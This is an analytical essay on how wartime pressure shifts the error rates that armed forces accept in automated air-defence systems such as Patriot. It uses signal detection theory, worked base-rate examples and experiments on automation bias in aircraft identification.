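# How Wartime Pressure Changes the Error Rates Institutions Accept in Automated Systems

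## Errors in automated weapons and who decides how many are acceptable

Automated weapons use computers to do some of the work of finding, identifying and attacking targets. Armed forces rely on them heavily in air defence, where missiles and aircraft move too fast for people to do the calculations. One well-documented example is Patriot, an American ground-based system that entered service in 1984 and later gained the ability to intercept ballistic missiles. A Patriot battery has a radar, launchers and a truck-mounted control station with a crew. In *Patriot Wars*, Hawley (2017), an Army engineering psychologist with more than 35 years of work on such systems, counts Patriot among the first American tactical systems able to apply lethal force with little direct human oversight.

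Any weapon of this kind can make two kinds of error. A false positive occurs when the system or its crew treats a friendly, civilian or non-existent object as hostile. A false negative, or missed threat, occurs when the crew does not recognise a hostile object or does not engage it in time. Fratricide, or friendly fire, is narrower than a false positive because it covers only mistaken attacks on one's own or allied forces, so a missile fired at an airliner does not count. The Pentagon retired the phrase "friendly fire" on 6 December 2026 (Schroppe, 2026, *Pentagon drops term 'friendly fire' in favor of 'incorrect targeting'*), two days after an American F-16 went down near the Strait of Hormuz. The new term, "incorrect targeting", also leaves out civilians, since it covers "the engagement of U.S. or allied forces by friendly units", according to *Pentagon Drops Term 'Friendly Fire' After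 US Fighter Jet Goes Down* (Frank, 2026).

The firing threshold is how strong the evidence that an object is hostile must be before a crew engages it. Lowering the threshold lets fewer attackers through but causes more friendly deaths, and raising it does the opposite. Better sensors and communications can reduce both errors at once, but with the equipment available at the time, somebody has to accept some mix of the two.

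### From radar echo to launch

The U.S. Army's field manual on air and missile defence (2020) divides an engagement into six steps: surveil, detect, track and identify, evaluate the threat and assign a weapon, engage, and assess. When something in the radar's sector reflects the beam strongly enough, the computer opens a track, a running record of the object's positions. An aircraft that stays behind a hill or below the radar's coverage leaves no track, and the crew may not learn of this missed threat until it attacks. Interference can also produce a track where there is no object, which is how one of the two fatal Patriot shootdowns of 2003 began.

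The system next classifies the track as a type of object, such as a fighter or a cruise missile. Identifying the object as friendly or hostile is a separate step, but in practice the classification can decide it. Ballistic missiles follow a distinctive path, and the Army generally considers them hostile, so once the computer has labelled a friendly jet as a missile, no one has much reason to ask whose it is. In the other 2003 shootdown, a Patriot battery mistook a British Tornado for a missile built to destroy air-defence systems. Brookings' *Understanding the errors introduced by military AI applications* traces the error partly to the way the system classified targets.

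A standard check for aircraft is identification friend or foe (IFF), in which a unit on the ground sends a radio query and a transponder on the aircraft answers, with encryption in the military version. The Office of Technology Assessment (1993), in *Avoiding Fratricide of Air and Sea Targets*, points out that such a system identifies only friends. An aircraft that doesn't answer may be an enemy, or it may be a friend with a broken transponder or the wrong code.

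None of the sounds that a gunner hears from the shoulder-fired Stinger missile means "enemy". According to *FM 44-46*, an Army manual, a correct encrypted reply from an aircraft produces a signal for "positive friend", and a reply on a second, less secure channel produces one for "possible friend". A wrong or missing reply produces a string of short beeps, meaning "unknown". If the gunner hears nothing, the equipment is faulty or unplugged.

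The weight a crew should give to an aircraft's failure to answer depends on the base rate, the share of observed aircraft that are hostile. Suppose 1,000 friendly aircraft and 10 hostile ones cross a battery's sector, and 5 percent of the friendly aircraft and all of the hostile ones fail to answer. Of the 60 silent aircraft, 50 are friendly, so a crew that fires on silence alone is wrong five times in six. If 1,000 hostile aircraft cross instead of 10, 50 of the 1,050 silent aircraft are friendly, and the same crew is wrong about one time in 21, even though the transponders are no more reliable. The Office of Technology Assessment concluded that in wars where the United States dominates the air, an unidentified aircraft picked at random is probably friendly, and its failure to answer will probably not justify firing.

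Radar can also identify an aircraft's engine type from waves reflected off the spinning blades, but the Boeing 757 airliner and the military C-17 transport share an engine type. Allies and enemies may also fly the same aircraft. Commanders therefore add what the Army calls procedural identification, which sorts aircraft by where, when and how high they fly. Friendly aircraft must stay out of a missile engagement zone, so a battery can treat anything that enters as hostile. Undefended corridors let friendly aircraft pass through, but a pilot who strays from one is likely to be mistaken for an enemy. Commanders also have to keep moving the corridors, because an enemy who discovers one can fly down it unharmed.

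By this stage the track has a label. *Patriot Air Defense System*, a chapter of an earlier Army manual, gives the choices as unknown, friendly and hostile, with a launch possible once a track is labeled hostile. The crew and computer still have to work out where the object is heading, when it will arrive and which launcher should engage it. If they take too long, they miss a threat they had correctly identified. They may still be able to correct a false positive after launch, because a "hold fire" order means stopping missiles already in flight if technically possible, whereas "cease fire" lets them continue to the target.

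### What the crew can still do

Patriot has two operating modes. In semi-automatic mode the system fires only if a person approves, and in automatic mode it fires unless a person stops it. The difference matters most when the crew hesitates or does not understand what it is looking at, because doing nothing risks a missed threat in semi-automatic mode but lets the system fire on a false positive in automatic mode.

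In semi-automatic mode, the crew can question the computer's label, bring in outside information such as a radio call to headquarters, and refuse to fire. In automatic mode, the crew has cruder controls. It can place an "engage hold" on a particular track, which prevents automatic fire at that track alone, or take its launchers out of ready status, which prevents them from firing at all. Hawley regards automatic mode as mostly all-or-none, with few points at which an operator can change an engagement already under way. In either mode, an operator may be able to abort the missile in flight if there is enough time.

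Ballistic missile engagements are too fast and too complex for a person to direct each step, and Hawley, a critic of the way the Army used automatic mode, accepts that a mass missile attack requires it. The Army now divides engagements by type of target. According to Brookings, crews may engage aircraft, helicopters and cruise missiles only in manual mode, where a person decides whether and when to fire, but they typically engage ballistic missiles in automatic mode. This division is sensible, but it depends on the target being classified correctly.

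A person with the formal power to intervene may also rarely use it. Automation bias is the tendency to accept a machine's recommendation without checking it, and long, quiet watches make it worse. Hawley argues that an automated system with a badly trained crew is fully automated in practice. He is hardly a neutral witness, since he had warned the Army about automatic mode in 1992, but the Army's own board of inquiry into the 2003 shootdowns also criticized the training as too reliant on rote drills.

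### Who sets the tolerance

Error tolerance is the rate or kind of error that an institution knowingly allows. It results from several settings that different people control, rather than from a single percentage that someone chooses.

Engineers write the classification criteria into the software. Commanders then add hostile criteria, the conditions under which a crew may declare an object hostile. The Army's examples for aircraft include attacking, appearing to be in an attack posture, and not providing an appropriate friendly code. The Stinger's beeps identify an aircraft that doesn't reply only as unknown, but the criteria in force that day may allow the crew to declare it hostile. Whoever writes the criteria can therefore change the firing threshold without modifying the weapon.

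Hostile criteria are part of the rules of engagement, the orders that state when a force may fire and on whose authority. In an American theatre of war, the joint force commander approves these rules. The area air defence commander, who is typically also the air component commander, establishes them for air and missile defence and uses them to control the battle. Army officers command the Patriot units but do not control their fire. Army doctrine treats the right of self-defence as inherent in all such rules, which is a large exception for a battery whose computer indicates that a missile is coming straight at it. In practice, a commander can remove this exception. Hawley reports that after the second shootdown of 2003, the Air Force barred Patriot units from firing on their own authority, even in self-defence.

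The bluntest setting is the weapons control status, which the area commander or a delegate can declare for a given time and place, or for one kind of aircraft or weapon. Under "weapons hold", units fire only in self-defence or on a specific order. Under "weapons tight", the normal status, they may fire only at objects they have identified as hostile. Under "weapons free", they may fire at anything they have not positively identified as friendly. Moving from tight to free matters only for unidentified aircraft, which crews may then shoot at without proof that they are hostile.

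In the 1991 Gulf War, Patriot operated under strict limits on firing at aircraft, staying on weapons hold throughout. Friendly aircraft repeatedly violated the Army's air defence areas, but there were no ground-to-air fratricides. The Office of Technology Assessment adds that Patriot also played essentially no role in defending against aircraft. A force can accept that limited role for its ground defences when its own fighters control the sky.

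The choice of who may authorise fire also trades one error for another. Under centralised control, a higher headquarters must approve each shot, which the U.S. Army says is meant to minimise the likelihood of hitting friendly aircraft. Under decentralised control, the headquarters mostly watches and steps in by exception, which makes a unit more likely to engage a hostile aircraft as soon as it comes within range. The Army expects the balance to shift under pressure. When air threats are imminent or the battle intensifies, commanders may delegate authority down to the leader of a team with a single vehicle-mounted Stinger launcher. If a unit loses all contact with headquarters, its commander takes full responsibility for firing under the existing rules.

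Someone decides that a weapon is good enough to field well before it is used. Operational tests, in which ordinary users try the weapon in realistic conditions, take place before or during fielding. In 2018 DOT&E, the Pentagon's office for such tests, reported that test data had supported the decision to field a Patriot upgrade meant partly to improve identification. The office's full report on the results is classified, so the public cannot know how many wrong identifications the Army thought acceptable.

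The Army gives "less than 10-percent leakage" as an example of a design goal, where leakage is the share of attackers that get through. This is slightly broader than missed threats, because it includes attackers that the defenders shot at but failed to hit. For ballistic missiles, the joint force commander also assigns each protected site a level from 0, which means no active defence and accepted risk, to 4, which means nearly leak-proof. The Army is less specific about fratricide and writes of mitigating its potential.

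### Why more errors need not mean more tolerance

War increases the number of errors even when no setting changes. Batteries engage more often and friendly aircraft fly more often, so there are more chances for error. Crews also get tired, radios fail and the airspace gets crowded. A rise in fratricides after the first week of a war is therefore weak evidence that anyone has decided to accept more of them. Tolerance can also rise without any errors occurring, as when a commander declares weapons free over an area that no friendly aircraft happens to enter.

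Error rates are more useful than error counts, but the choice of divisor can reverse the result. The example below compares a quiet month with a month of heavy attack for an invented air defence force. An "observation" is one battery assessing one friendly aircraft on one occasion.

| | Quiet month | Heavy attack |
|---|---|---|
| Friendly aircraft shot down | 1 | 4 |
| Engagements | 5 | 100 |
| Friendly flights | 10,000 | 20,000 |
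| Observations of friendly aircraft | 50,000 | 400,000 |
| Errors per engagement | 1 in 5 | 1 in 25 |
| Errors per flight | 1 in 10,000 | 1 in 5,000 |
| Errors per observation | 1 in 50,000 | 1 in 100,000 |

The force lost four times as many aircraft in the second month as in the first. Its error rate per engagement fell to a fifth and its error rate per observation halved, but the risk to its own pilots per flight doubled. All of these figures are correct. A pilot will care about the risk per flight, and an engineer comparing two versions of the software will want the rate per observation. The rate per engagement is the most likely to mislead, because it falls whenever the enemy sends more real missiles to shoot at, even if the crews treat friendly aircraft exactly as before.

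The error rate in a real case can vary widely depending on what the errors are measured against. For the 2003 invasion of Iraq, Hawley counts two fratricides in 11 Patriot engagements, or 18 percent. Friendly aircraft flew about 41,000 sorties in the first 30 days, so the same two fratricides amount to roughly one per 20,000 sorties.

Evidence that an institution's tolerance for errors has changed has to come from its decisions. The most direct evidence is a lowered firing threshold, such as a software change that lets a weaker match count as a missile, but armed forces rarely publish such settings. A loosened rule of engagement is easier to find, but it may not mean that more errors are accepted. If the share of hostile aircraft has risen, the looser rule may cause no more mistakes per shot than the old one did. A waiver, which is formal permission to skip or postpone a required test, review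 or standard, shows that officials agreed to go ahead knowing less about a weapon's errors than their own rules demanded. The best evidence is a stated figure for the errors an institution will accept, provided that crews actually work to it.

Leaving a fault in place can also count as accepting errors, if officials knew of it and had some means of fixing it. Patriot comes close to meeting both conditions. Hawley wrote in 2017 that incidents like those of 2003 still occurred in operational tests of software upgrades, particularly when events did not go as planned, and that the Army had not adopted the new approaches to training that specialists had recommended. But the military did restrict firing after the second shootdown, when the Air Force took away the batteries' authority to fire. The Air Force still controlled every Patriot shot when Hawley wrote.

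## How the threat of loss changes the threshold for firing

After the 2003 shootdowns the Air Force in effect raised Patriot's firing threshold, because a battery now needed someone else's approval as well as its own evidence. To judge whether such a change is an improvement, we need some idea of where the threshold should be. The usual starting point is signal detection theory, a branch of statistics that engineers developed for electronic signals. *The theory of signal detectability* (Peterson, Birdsall and Fox, 1954) considers an observer who receives a fluctuating voltage for a fixed time and must decide whether it is pure noise or noise with a signal in it. The paper works out what method the observer should use and what receiver would carry it out. Psychologists soon applied the theory to people, beginning with *A decision-making theory of visual detection* (Tanner and Swets, 1954),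 which dealt with observers trying to spot a light against a uniformly lit background. An air defence crew deciding whether a track is a missile or a friendly jet has much the same problem.

### The firing rule

Friendly and hostile objects can look alike on a radar, so almost any piece of evidence could come from either. The choice between them depends on how much more often hostile objects produce that evidence than friendly ones do, which is called the likelihood ratio. Tanner (1961), in *Physiological Implications of Psychophysical Data*, sets out a proof by Fox that this ratio contains everything in the evidence that bears on the choice. If an observer wants to catch as many signals as possible but incurs a fixed penalty for each false alarm, the best rule is to report a signal for every pattern on the screen that comes from real signals often enough to outweigh the penalty, and for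 no others. This amounts to reporting a signal whenever the likelihood ratio exceeds a fixed number.

Swets, Dawes and Monahan (2000), in *Psychological Science Can Improve Diagnostic Decisions*, give the formula for that number, which they credit to Peterson and his co-authors. In air defence terms, a crew should fire when

p(evidence | hostile) / p(evidence | friendly) > (friendly objects / hostile objects) × (cost of a false positive / cost of a missed threat)

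The left-hand side is the likelihood ratio. In the earlier example of aircraft that fail to answer an IFF query, every hostile aircraft was silent and so were 5 percent of the friendly ones, so silence has a ratio of 20. The right-hand side is the firing threshold, which starts from the base rate, written as the odds that an aircraft is friendly. If both errors are equally harmful, the threshold equals those odds. With 1,000 friendly aircraft and 10 hostile ones, the threshold is 100, so silence is not enough to justify firing. With 1,000 of each, the threshold drops to 1, and silence is more than enough.

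The threshold then depends on the costs of the two errors. In the full formula, Swets and his co-authors add the benefit of each correct decision to the cost of the matching error, so the "cost of a false positive" is the whole difference between letting a friendly aircraft land and shooting it down. The cost of a missed threat should likewise include only the harm that a shot would have prevented. If interceptors hit half the time, that cost is half what it would be if they always hit. Only the ratio of the two costs matters, so a commander has to decide how many friendly aircraft are worth losing to stop one missile, but does not have to assign an absolute value to an aircrew's lives.

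If a missed threat and a false positive do equal harm, a crew should fire once an object is more likely to be hostile than not. If a missed threat does ten times as much harm, the crew should fire at anything with more than a 1 in 11 chance of being hostile. About ten in eleven objects just above that limit are friendly, so a careful crew following this policy can look reckless. McKay and Efferson (2010), in *The Subtleties of Error Management*, show that most of the fall in the required probability comes with the first tenfold difference in harm. Going from equal harm to a ratio of ten to one cuts it from 50 percent to 9 percent, while going on to a hundred to one only cuts it to 1 percent.

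Tanner's "ideal observer" computes the ratio and applies the threshold without error. Tanner thought that few people would expect a human to match it, but the formula is still a useful benchmark for a crew because it separates what the crew sees from the outcomes it wants to avoid.

### An example with 41,000 friendly flights and nine missiles

The 2003 invasion of Iraq provides realistic numbers for the base rate. According to the Defense Science Board (2005), a committee that advises the Pentagon, coalition aircraft flew about 41,000 sorties, while nine ballistic missiles threatened the areas Patriot was defending. Everything else in this example is invented.

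Suppose the system observes each object once and reduces the evidence to a single score. Scores for friendly aircraft follow a normal distribution, or bell curve, with a mean of 0 and a standard deviation (a measure of spread) of 1. Scores for missiles follow a curve of the same width with a mean of 4. The curves cross at 2, where a missile and a friendly aircraft are equally likely to produce that score. The likelihood ratio, which is how many times as likely a missile is as a friendly aircraft to produce a given score, rises from 1 at that point to about 55 at a score of 3 and about 2,981 at a score of 4.

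| Situation | Firing threshold | Friendly aircraft engaged (of 41,000) | Missiles missed (of 9) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Equal costs | 4,556 | 0.8 | 4.9 (54%) |
| A missed missile costs ten times as much | 456 | 8.5 | 2.9 (32%) |
| Threshold suited to a raid with as many enemies as friends | 1 | 930 | 0.2 (2.3%) |
| Equal costs, averages 6 apart instead of 4 | 4,556 | 0.2 | 0.5 (5.5%) |

These figures are averages over many imaginary campaigns, so 0.8 means about four friendly aircraft in every five campaigns.

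If firing on a friendly aircraft and missing a missile count as equally bad, the threshold for firing is 41,000 divided by 9, or about 4,556. A typical missile, with a score of 4, has a likelihood ratio of only 2,981, so the crew does not fire. The best available policy therefore misses more than half of the missiles. Friendly aircraft are so common that a score of 4 is still more likely to come from one of them than from a missile.

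If missing a missile does ten times as much harm as engaging a friendly aircraft, rather than the same amount, the threshold falls to a tenth of its former value. The crew then engages nearly eight more friendly aircraft and stops two more missiles. This reduces the total harm by about a quarter, counting each missile as ten aircraft, though it would do much more harm than it prevented if the two errors were equally harmful. Lowering the threshold further, to 1, would stop between two and three more missiles, but the crew would also engage more than 900 additional friendly aircraft.

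The bottom row of the table shows the effect of better equipment. Increasing the distance between the averages from 4 to 6 represents a better sensor or a more reliable IFF system, and it reduces both errors, which no change of threshold could do. *Avoiding Fratricide* (1993), another chapter of the Office of Technology Assessment's study, describes a computer simulation of land combat in which either perfect identification equipment or perfect knowledge of everyone's location eliminated fratricide. Such improvements take years, though, while a commander can change a threshold with a single order. Better equipment also doesn't make up for a badly chosen threshold. With the averages 6 apart and a threshold of 1, the crew would still engage about 55 friendly aircraft.

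Patriot crews engaged all nine missiles and two friendly aircraft in 2003, so the real system evidently distinguished missiles from aircraft better than the one in the example. The example also unrealistically assumes a single look. Coalition forces had about 60 Patriot fire units in the field, and the Defense Science Board put the possible observations of friendly aircraft in the millions. At the equal-cost threshold, a million independent looks at friendly aircraft would produce about 20 false positives. Real looks are not independent, since an aircraft with a broken transponder will fail to respond every time. Missiles also get more than one look.

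Besides firing or holding fire, the crew can wait for another look. Swets applied signal detection theory to listeners who could hear a tone in background noise several times, where the best error rates also depend on how much is lost by observing again. A battery crew mostly loses time, and that loss becomes more dangerous as a missile gets closer, which is itself a reason to fire on weaker evidence.

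An institution may prefer to set a maximum false-positive rate and catch as many threats as it can within that limit, rather than weigh the consequences of each kind of error. Swets and his co-authors call this a legitimate goal and give 10 percent as an example of a limit. For 41,000 friendly flights, a 10 percent limit would allow 4,100 mistaken engagements. A rate that is tolerable in one setting can be catastrophic in another, and an institution may overlook this if it doesn't multiply the rate by the number of friendly objects.

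### Why a force under attack may be right to fire sooner

The formula supports accepting more false positives under attack. An attack can increase the harm from a missed threat or the share of objects that are hostile, and either change lowers the best threshold for firing. A force that still required as much evidence as in peacetime would lose more people in total.

The Office of Technology Assessment compares the defence of an aircraft carrier with the defence of a large area. A single attacker that reaches a carrier can disable it for a long time and put all its aircraft and crew at risk. During hostilities, the Navy therefore assumed that an aircraft approaching a carrier was hostile unless it could prove that it was friendly, or at least not threatening. NATO's planned defence of Europe had several layers of fighters and missiles, so an intruder that got through one layer would meet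 the next. Area defenders therefore assumed that an unknown aircraft might be friendly until they had positive evidence that it was hostile. A mistaken shot would kill a friendly crew in either case, but letting an attacker through was more dangerous when defending a carrier.

Ground troops' situation is often more like the carrier's than NATO's. In tank battles the side that shoots first has a large advantage, so a tank commander who hesitates may die. The Office of Technology Assessment describes such a shooter as his own "high-value" target. The more danger he perceives, the less proof he needs that a target is an enemy before he shoots. In grave danger, he may shoot unless he is highly confident that the target is *not* an enemy.

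The acceptable rate of friendly fire also depends on the stakes of the war. Friendly fire killed 35 of the 148 Americans who died in combat in the 1991 Gulf War, or 24 percent, but those 35 deaths equal well under 1 percent of the 20,000 or more enemy dead. The Office of Technology Assessment thought it made more sense to compare friendly fire deaths with enemy losses in a war against an equal, where relative attrition helps decide who wins, and with total American deaths when victory is not in much doubt. This seems right, and it means that a country fighting for survival could reasonably accept a fratricide rate that would be a scandal in a smaller war.

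Strict rules can also lead to friendly deaths. As a force tightens its precautions against fratricide, deaths from friendly fire fall but deaths from enemy fire eventually rise, so total losses are lowest at an intermediate level of precaution. Some critics alleged that overly strict identification requirements let an Iraqi fighter escape in 1991, and that it later shot down an American jet. The Pentagon was uncertain but believed that a surface-to-air missile had brought the jet down.

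A change in the base rate can have a larger effect than a change in how bad each error is judged to be, and it requires no change in anyone's values. Suppose both errors in the example are equally bad, but the enemy fires 900 missiles instead of 9. The best threshold falls from 4,556 to about 46. The crew now engages about 64 friendly aircraft instead of fewer than one, which looks like a collapse in standards, but it misses about 133 missiles instead of the 488 or so it would have missed with the old threshold.

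### When the shift is a mistake

All of this assumes that the crew or its commander has correctly judged the base rate and the harm each kind of error would do. A threshold can also fall because someone has misjudged one of these, and an outside observer can't tell the two kinds of shift apart.

Commanders can easily misjudge the harm an error does when it falls on other people. Suppose a missed missile and a lost friendly aircraft do equal harm, but the battery's commander counts all of the harm from the missile and only a tenth from the aircraft. The battery will use the ten-to-one threshold and engage nearly eight more friendly aircraft to stop two missiles. Inside the battery, this looks like a sensible response to danger. The formula doesn't prevent the mistake, because it uses whatever values the commander enters.

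The force does bear some of the loss when it kills outsiders by mistake. The Office of Technology Assessment argues that a death from friendly fire always does more political and psychological damage than a death from enemy fire. American aircraft killed nine British soldiers in the Gulf War, which caused considerable political controversy in Britain. Allied governments can get headquarters to take their concerns into account, but the passengers of an airliner, particularly a foreign one, probably have much less influence on the threshold beforehand. This is a good reason to let someone responsible for everyone in the airspace decide how much weight to give each kind of error, rather than the unit that expects to be hit. A commander who counts every life equally may still favor a lower threshold, because a missile aimed at a crowded base may threaten far more people than one mistaken shot.

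A threshold may also stay in place after the conditions that justified it have changed. If the crew in the example sets its threshold at 46 for 900 missiles and keeps it there after the attacks fall back to 9, it will engage about 64 friendly aircraft instead of 0.8 and stop between three and four more missiles. The Defense Science Board found a similar mismatch in Patriot's operation in 2003. The system used a largely automatic protocol suited to heavy missile attacks, but the war had more than 4,000 friendly sorties for every missile. Patriot's setting came from a war planners had prepared for, while the crew's was left over from earlier attacks, but both were based on too high a base rate of missiles.

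Commanders have some reason to wait before raising the threshold again, because attacks can resume without warning and raising it too early will let missiles through. That risk justifies a delay, perhaps a long one if orders reach the batteries slowly. The case for waiting is much weaker once weeks of quiet have made another large raid unlikely, and a commander who still keeps the threshold low should then have to state how many attackers are expected.

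Fear is harder to correct because it can affect the calculation twice. Danger increases the harm of missing a threat, which properly lowers the threshold for firing, but it is not in itself evidence about the object on the screen. A crew that fires sooner because a mistake could kill it is following the formula. If its fear also makes the object seem more likely to be hostile, the crew has counted the same danger again. In the example, treating a missed missile as ten times as harmful as engaging a friendly aircraft lowers the threshold from 4,556 to 456. If the crew also overestimates the odds that an object is hostile by a factor of ten, the effective threshold falls to 46, and the crew engages 64 friendly aircraft instead of 8.5. It stops one or two more missiles, but the total harm roughly doubles, even with missiles weighted ten to one.

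Training data give some idea of how the threat of loss might change the threshold for firing. The Office of Technology Assessment reports that an air defence unit that has just come under simulated attack is much more likely to judge the next aircraft hostile than a unit that has just seen a friendly one fly over, although nobody teaches gunners to do this. Some of the shift is reasonable, because attackers often arrive in groups, so one hostile aircraft makes another more likely. Whether the gunners overreact depends on how often the next aircraft is hostile.

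Results from tank exercises are similarly ambiguous. Mistaken attacks become less common as the range shortens and targets get easier to recognise, but they become common again at very short range. The Office of Technology Assessment blames the stress and confusion of close combat, which would mean that crews are less able to tell friend from enemy. But a crew that close to an unknown tank also has a great deal to lose by waiting, so it might fire on a friendly tank before making sure, even if stress hasn't affected its judgment.

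### Error management theory and its critics

Some psychologists think evolution has built a threshold of this kind into people. Haselton and Buss (2000), in *Error Management Theory*, applied to natural selection the engineering principle that a warning device should be biased towards its less harmful error. If one kind of mistake repeatedly harmed our ancestors more than the other, selection would favour minds prone to the less harmful mistake, even if they made more mistakes overall. The original evidence came from students' judgments of romantic and sexual intentions, which are very different from air defence decisions. Haselton and Nettle (2006), in *The Paranoid Optimist*, extended the theory to many other judgments, including when an approaching object will arrive.

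Johnson, Blumstein and colleagues (2013), in *The evolution of error*, compare such biases to a smoke alarm, which goes off for burnt toast because a false alarm does far less harm than a missed fire. They also cite the political scientist Philip Tetlock's argument that a state does better to overestimate its rivals' hostility and arm itself than to assume they are benign and risk an attack. They acknowledge that this is reasoning rather than measurement. It is also weaker than the smoke alarm case, because a rival that sees its neighbour arming may arm in turn, which makes the false positive more harmful.

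According to error management theory, a soldier under fire who sees enemies everywhere is showing an adaptation rather than a malfunction. McKay and Efferson accept that leaning towards the less harmful error can be the best way to act, but they deny that it requires a distorted belief. In their example, George Clooney is in a singles bar and knows that exactly 2 percent of women would welcome his advances. He minds missed chances so much that he would approach a woman even if the chance were only 1 percent. He therefore approaches every woman he meets and is rejected 98 percent of the time, without holding a single false belief. In the same way, a battery crew can think an object is probably friendly and fire at it anyway. On this account, the theory reduces to ordinary expected utility theory, which recommends the action with the best average result and is already part of the firing formula.

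They make the same point about approaching objects. Expecting an object too early is better than expecting it too late, but estimating its arrival time correctly and preparing early is better still. A distorted estimate helps only if something prevents people from forming accurate ones. McKay and Efferson suggested that accurate estimates might take too much brain circuitry, or that a general-purpose mind might have to do worse at some tasks to do better at others, but left others to evaluate these ideas. Johnson and his co-authors later gave a longer list of possible reasons: people may lack good information about the odds and costs, or find the calculation too taxing, and a built-in bias may work faster or have been easier for evolution to produce.

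Error management theory may help explain why frightened people fire early, but it gives an institution little reason to build the same bias into its estimates. An evolved bias would reflect the costs people faced in the distant past, which did not include shooting down an airliner. The need for speed could plausibly excuse the bias in a gunner with a few seconds to decide, but it is a weak justification for an armed force, which can have its analysts estimate how likely an object is to be hostile, its commanders decide how much risk to accept, and a computer do the arithmetic.

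The critics' argument also limits what anyone can infer from a rise in mistaken shootdowns. McKay and Efferson show mathematically that people may lean harder towards the less serious error because they think danger is more likely, think the more serious error would do more harm, or have become surer that one error is worse than the other. Infinitely many combinations of these beliefs produce the same behaviour. To find out which belief has changed, researchers have to ask people how likely they think danger is, separately from their decisions, or make the two errors equally serious so that only the estimated likelihood can affect the choice.

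## Experiments on how soldiers and civilians judge machine errors

Experimenters can control the harm that each kind of error does and measure how people respond, which nobody can do in a war. Most experiments on military automation have tested the narrower question of whether people accept a machine's advice when it is wrong. *What is Human in Judgment?* (Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin, 2026) compared 236 cadets at West Point, the US Military Academy, with 702 members of the public from nine countries who were aged 25 or younger and had some university education.

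### Following a machine's advice

In each round, participants looked at a picture of an aircraft and decided from its wings, wing tips and tail whether it belonged to their own country's military or an adversary's. They completed five practice rounds with feedback and no time limit, then ten test rounds in which part of the aircraft was hidden and they had 10 or 7 seconds to answer. In about eight out of nine test rounds, they then received advice from an AI algorithm or a human analyst and could change their first answer. The researchers described the adviser either as having "undergone extensive testing and training" or as still in testing, and they made the advice right or wrong at random. They measured automation bias only in the five easier test rounds, because the harder pictures hid one feature completely, so participants could not check the advice.

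| | Cadets | Public |
|---|---|---|
| Correct answers in practice | 77% | 52% |
| Changed answer after advice from any source | 14% | 23% |
| Followed wrong AI advice (share of all easier rounds with AI advice) | 3.9% | 9.0% |
| Followed wrong AI advice (share of easier rounds with wrong AI advice, adjusted) | 8.3% | 18.2% |
| Counted as rejecting correct AI advice (share of all easier rounds with AI advice) | 44.4% | 45.1% |

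The cadets followed wrong AI advice less than half as often as the public. The paper also gives a second, lower set of overall switching rates, 6.5 percent for the cadets and 11.6 percent for the public, and does not explain why the two sets differ. In both sets, the cadets switched roughly 60 percent as often as the public.

Part of the gap may reflect skill. The public got 52 percent of the practice rounds right, when guessing would have scored 50, and people who can do a task have less reason to change their answers. But the gap remains after adjusting for practice scores, age, sex, and knowledge of and trust in AI. Kahn and colleagues think military education probably helps, though they acknowledge they cannot prove it. The cadets were volunteers, and they took part in 2025, three years after the public did, by which time chatbots had become common.

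Algorithm aversion, the opposite of automation bias, is rejecting a machine's advice despite good reason to rely on it. It can also kill people. Kahn and colleagues cite the USS *Vincennes*, whose crew shot down an Iranian airliner in 1988. Kahn and colleagues say the ship's combat system had identified the plane correctly, but the crew rejected the identification. They conclude from their experiment that aversion was equally common among soldiers and civilians, and far more common than automation bias.

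This conclusion looks doubtful because the analysis seems to include rounds in which the AI's advice agreed with the participant's first answer. Someone who was right, received correct advice and kept their answer would then count as rejecting the advice. The 702 members of the public played 3,510 easier rounds, and AI advice came in about 45 percent of rounds, so they would have received it in about 1,580, close to the 1,592 rounds analyzed. This problem affects the finding on automation bias less. Wrong advice can only mislead people whose first answer was right, and the cadets were better at the task, so they probably gave more right first answers.

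The cadets also switched more often when the adviser was described as having finished extensive testing (8.5 percent of rounds) than when it was not (4.6 percent), with little difference between human and machine advisers. The matched public switched about equally often in both cases. A warning that a system is still in testing might therefore make trained users more careful. But the advice was wrong half the time under either description, so the claim of extensive testing gave the cadets unwarranted confidence in the adviser.

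In an earlier experiment with the public, reported in *Bending the Automation Bias Curve*, Horowitz and Kahn (2023) gave the same task to about 9,000 adults in the United States, Russia, China and six other countries. Respondents changed their answer in 23 percent of the rounds with advice. When the advice came from an AI, the predicted rate of changing answers was 20 percent among people with the least background in AI, peaked at 25 percent among those with somewhat more, and fell to 16 percent among those with the most. Horowitz and Kahn compare this to the Dunning-Kruger effect, in which a little knowledge makes people overconfident.

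Respondents switched their answers to follow AI advice about 3.5 percentage points more often in the harder rounds. This is weak evidence about time pressure, because the harder rounds also hid more of the aircraft and always came last. Both experiments also count a change from "friendly" to "enemy" the same as the reverse, so they can show that people deferred to a machine but not that it made them more ready to shoot.

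Holbrook, Holman and colleagues (2024), in *Overtrust in AI Recommendations About Whether or Not to Kill*, did look at the direction of the change. In one of their experiments, 135 people played a drone operator who had to remember whether a briefly shown target carried an enemy or a civilian symbol. A humanoid robot then agreed or disagreed at random. When it disagreed, participants reversed their identification 58 percent of the time, and their accuracy fell from 72 to 54 percent. The 58 percent is closer to the 23 percent in the aircraft task than it looks, because it is a share of disagreements only, while the 23 percent is a share of all rounds. Random advice on a two-way choice contradicts people half the time, so 23 percent of all rounds could mean as many as 46 percent of disagreements.

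Participants who had first identified a target as a civilian were less likely to change their minds than those who had first identified an enemy. The robot's advice was therefore more likely to dissuade people from a strike than to persuade them to make one. All participants had been reminded that mistakes could kill children, and none were under fire. A crew that has just lost people to a missile has seen the harm of mistaking an enemy for a civilian, and might well be easier to persuade to strike than to hold back.

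Removing a machine may not immediately end its influence on people's judgment. *Humans inherit artificial intelligence biases* (2023) reports three experiments in which people who had worked with a biased AI kept making its characteristic mistakes after the researchers removed it. They also extended the bias to ambiguous cases. If weapon crews respond the same way, switching from automatic to manual operation after an accident would not immediately restore independent judgment.

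### Officers' trust in AI-enabled weapons

More senior people decide whether a force uses such a machine at all. In October 2023, Lushenko surveyed officers at the US Army and Naval War Colleges (*AI, trust, and the war room*, 2026). Each officer read nine descriptions of a new AI-enabled technology in a large war against a peer adversary and rated how much they trusted it. The descriptions randomly varied nine features, including precision, autonomy, civilian deaths, soldiers saved and which other country had adopted the technology. This design, called a conjoint experiment, lets the researcher estimate the average effect of each feature separately.

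On a scale from 0 to 1, the highest level of civilian deaths reduced officers' trust by 0.31 compared with the lowest. Maximum precision raised trust by 0.11 over moderate precision, and full autonomy reduced it by 0.09 compared with shared human and machine control. The sizes of these effects don't show how much more officers care about civilian deaths than about precision, because a wider range usually produces a larger effect, and deaths ranged from at most two to more than a thousand while precision varied much less.

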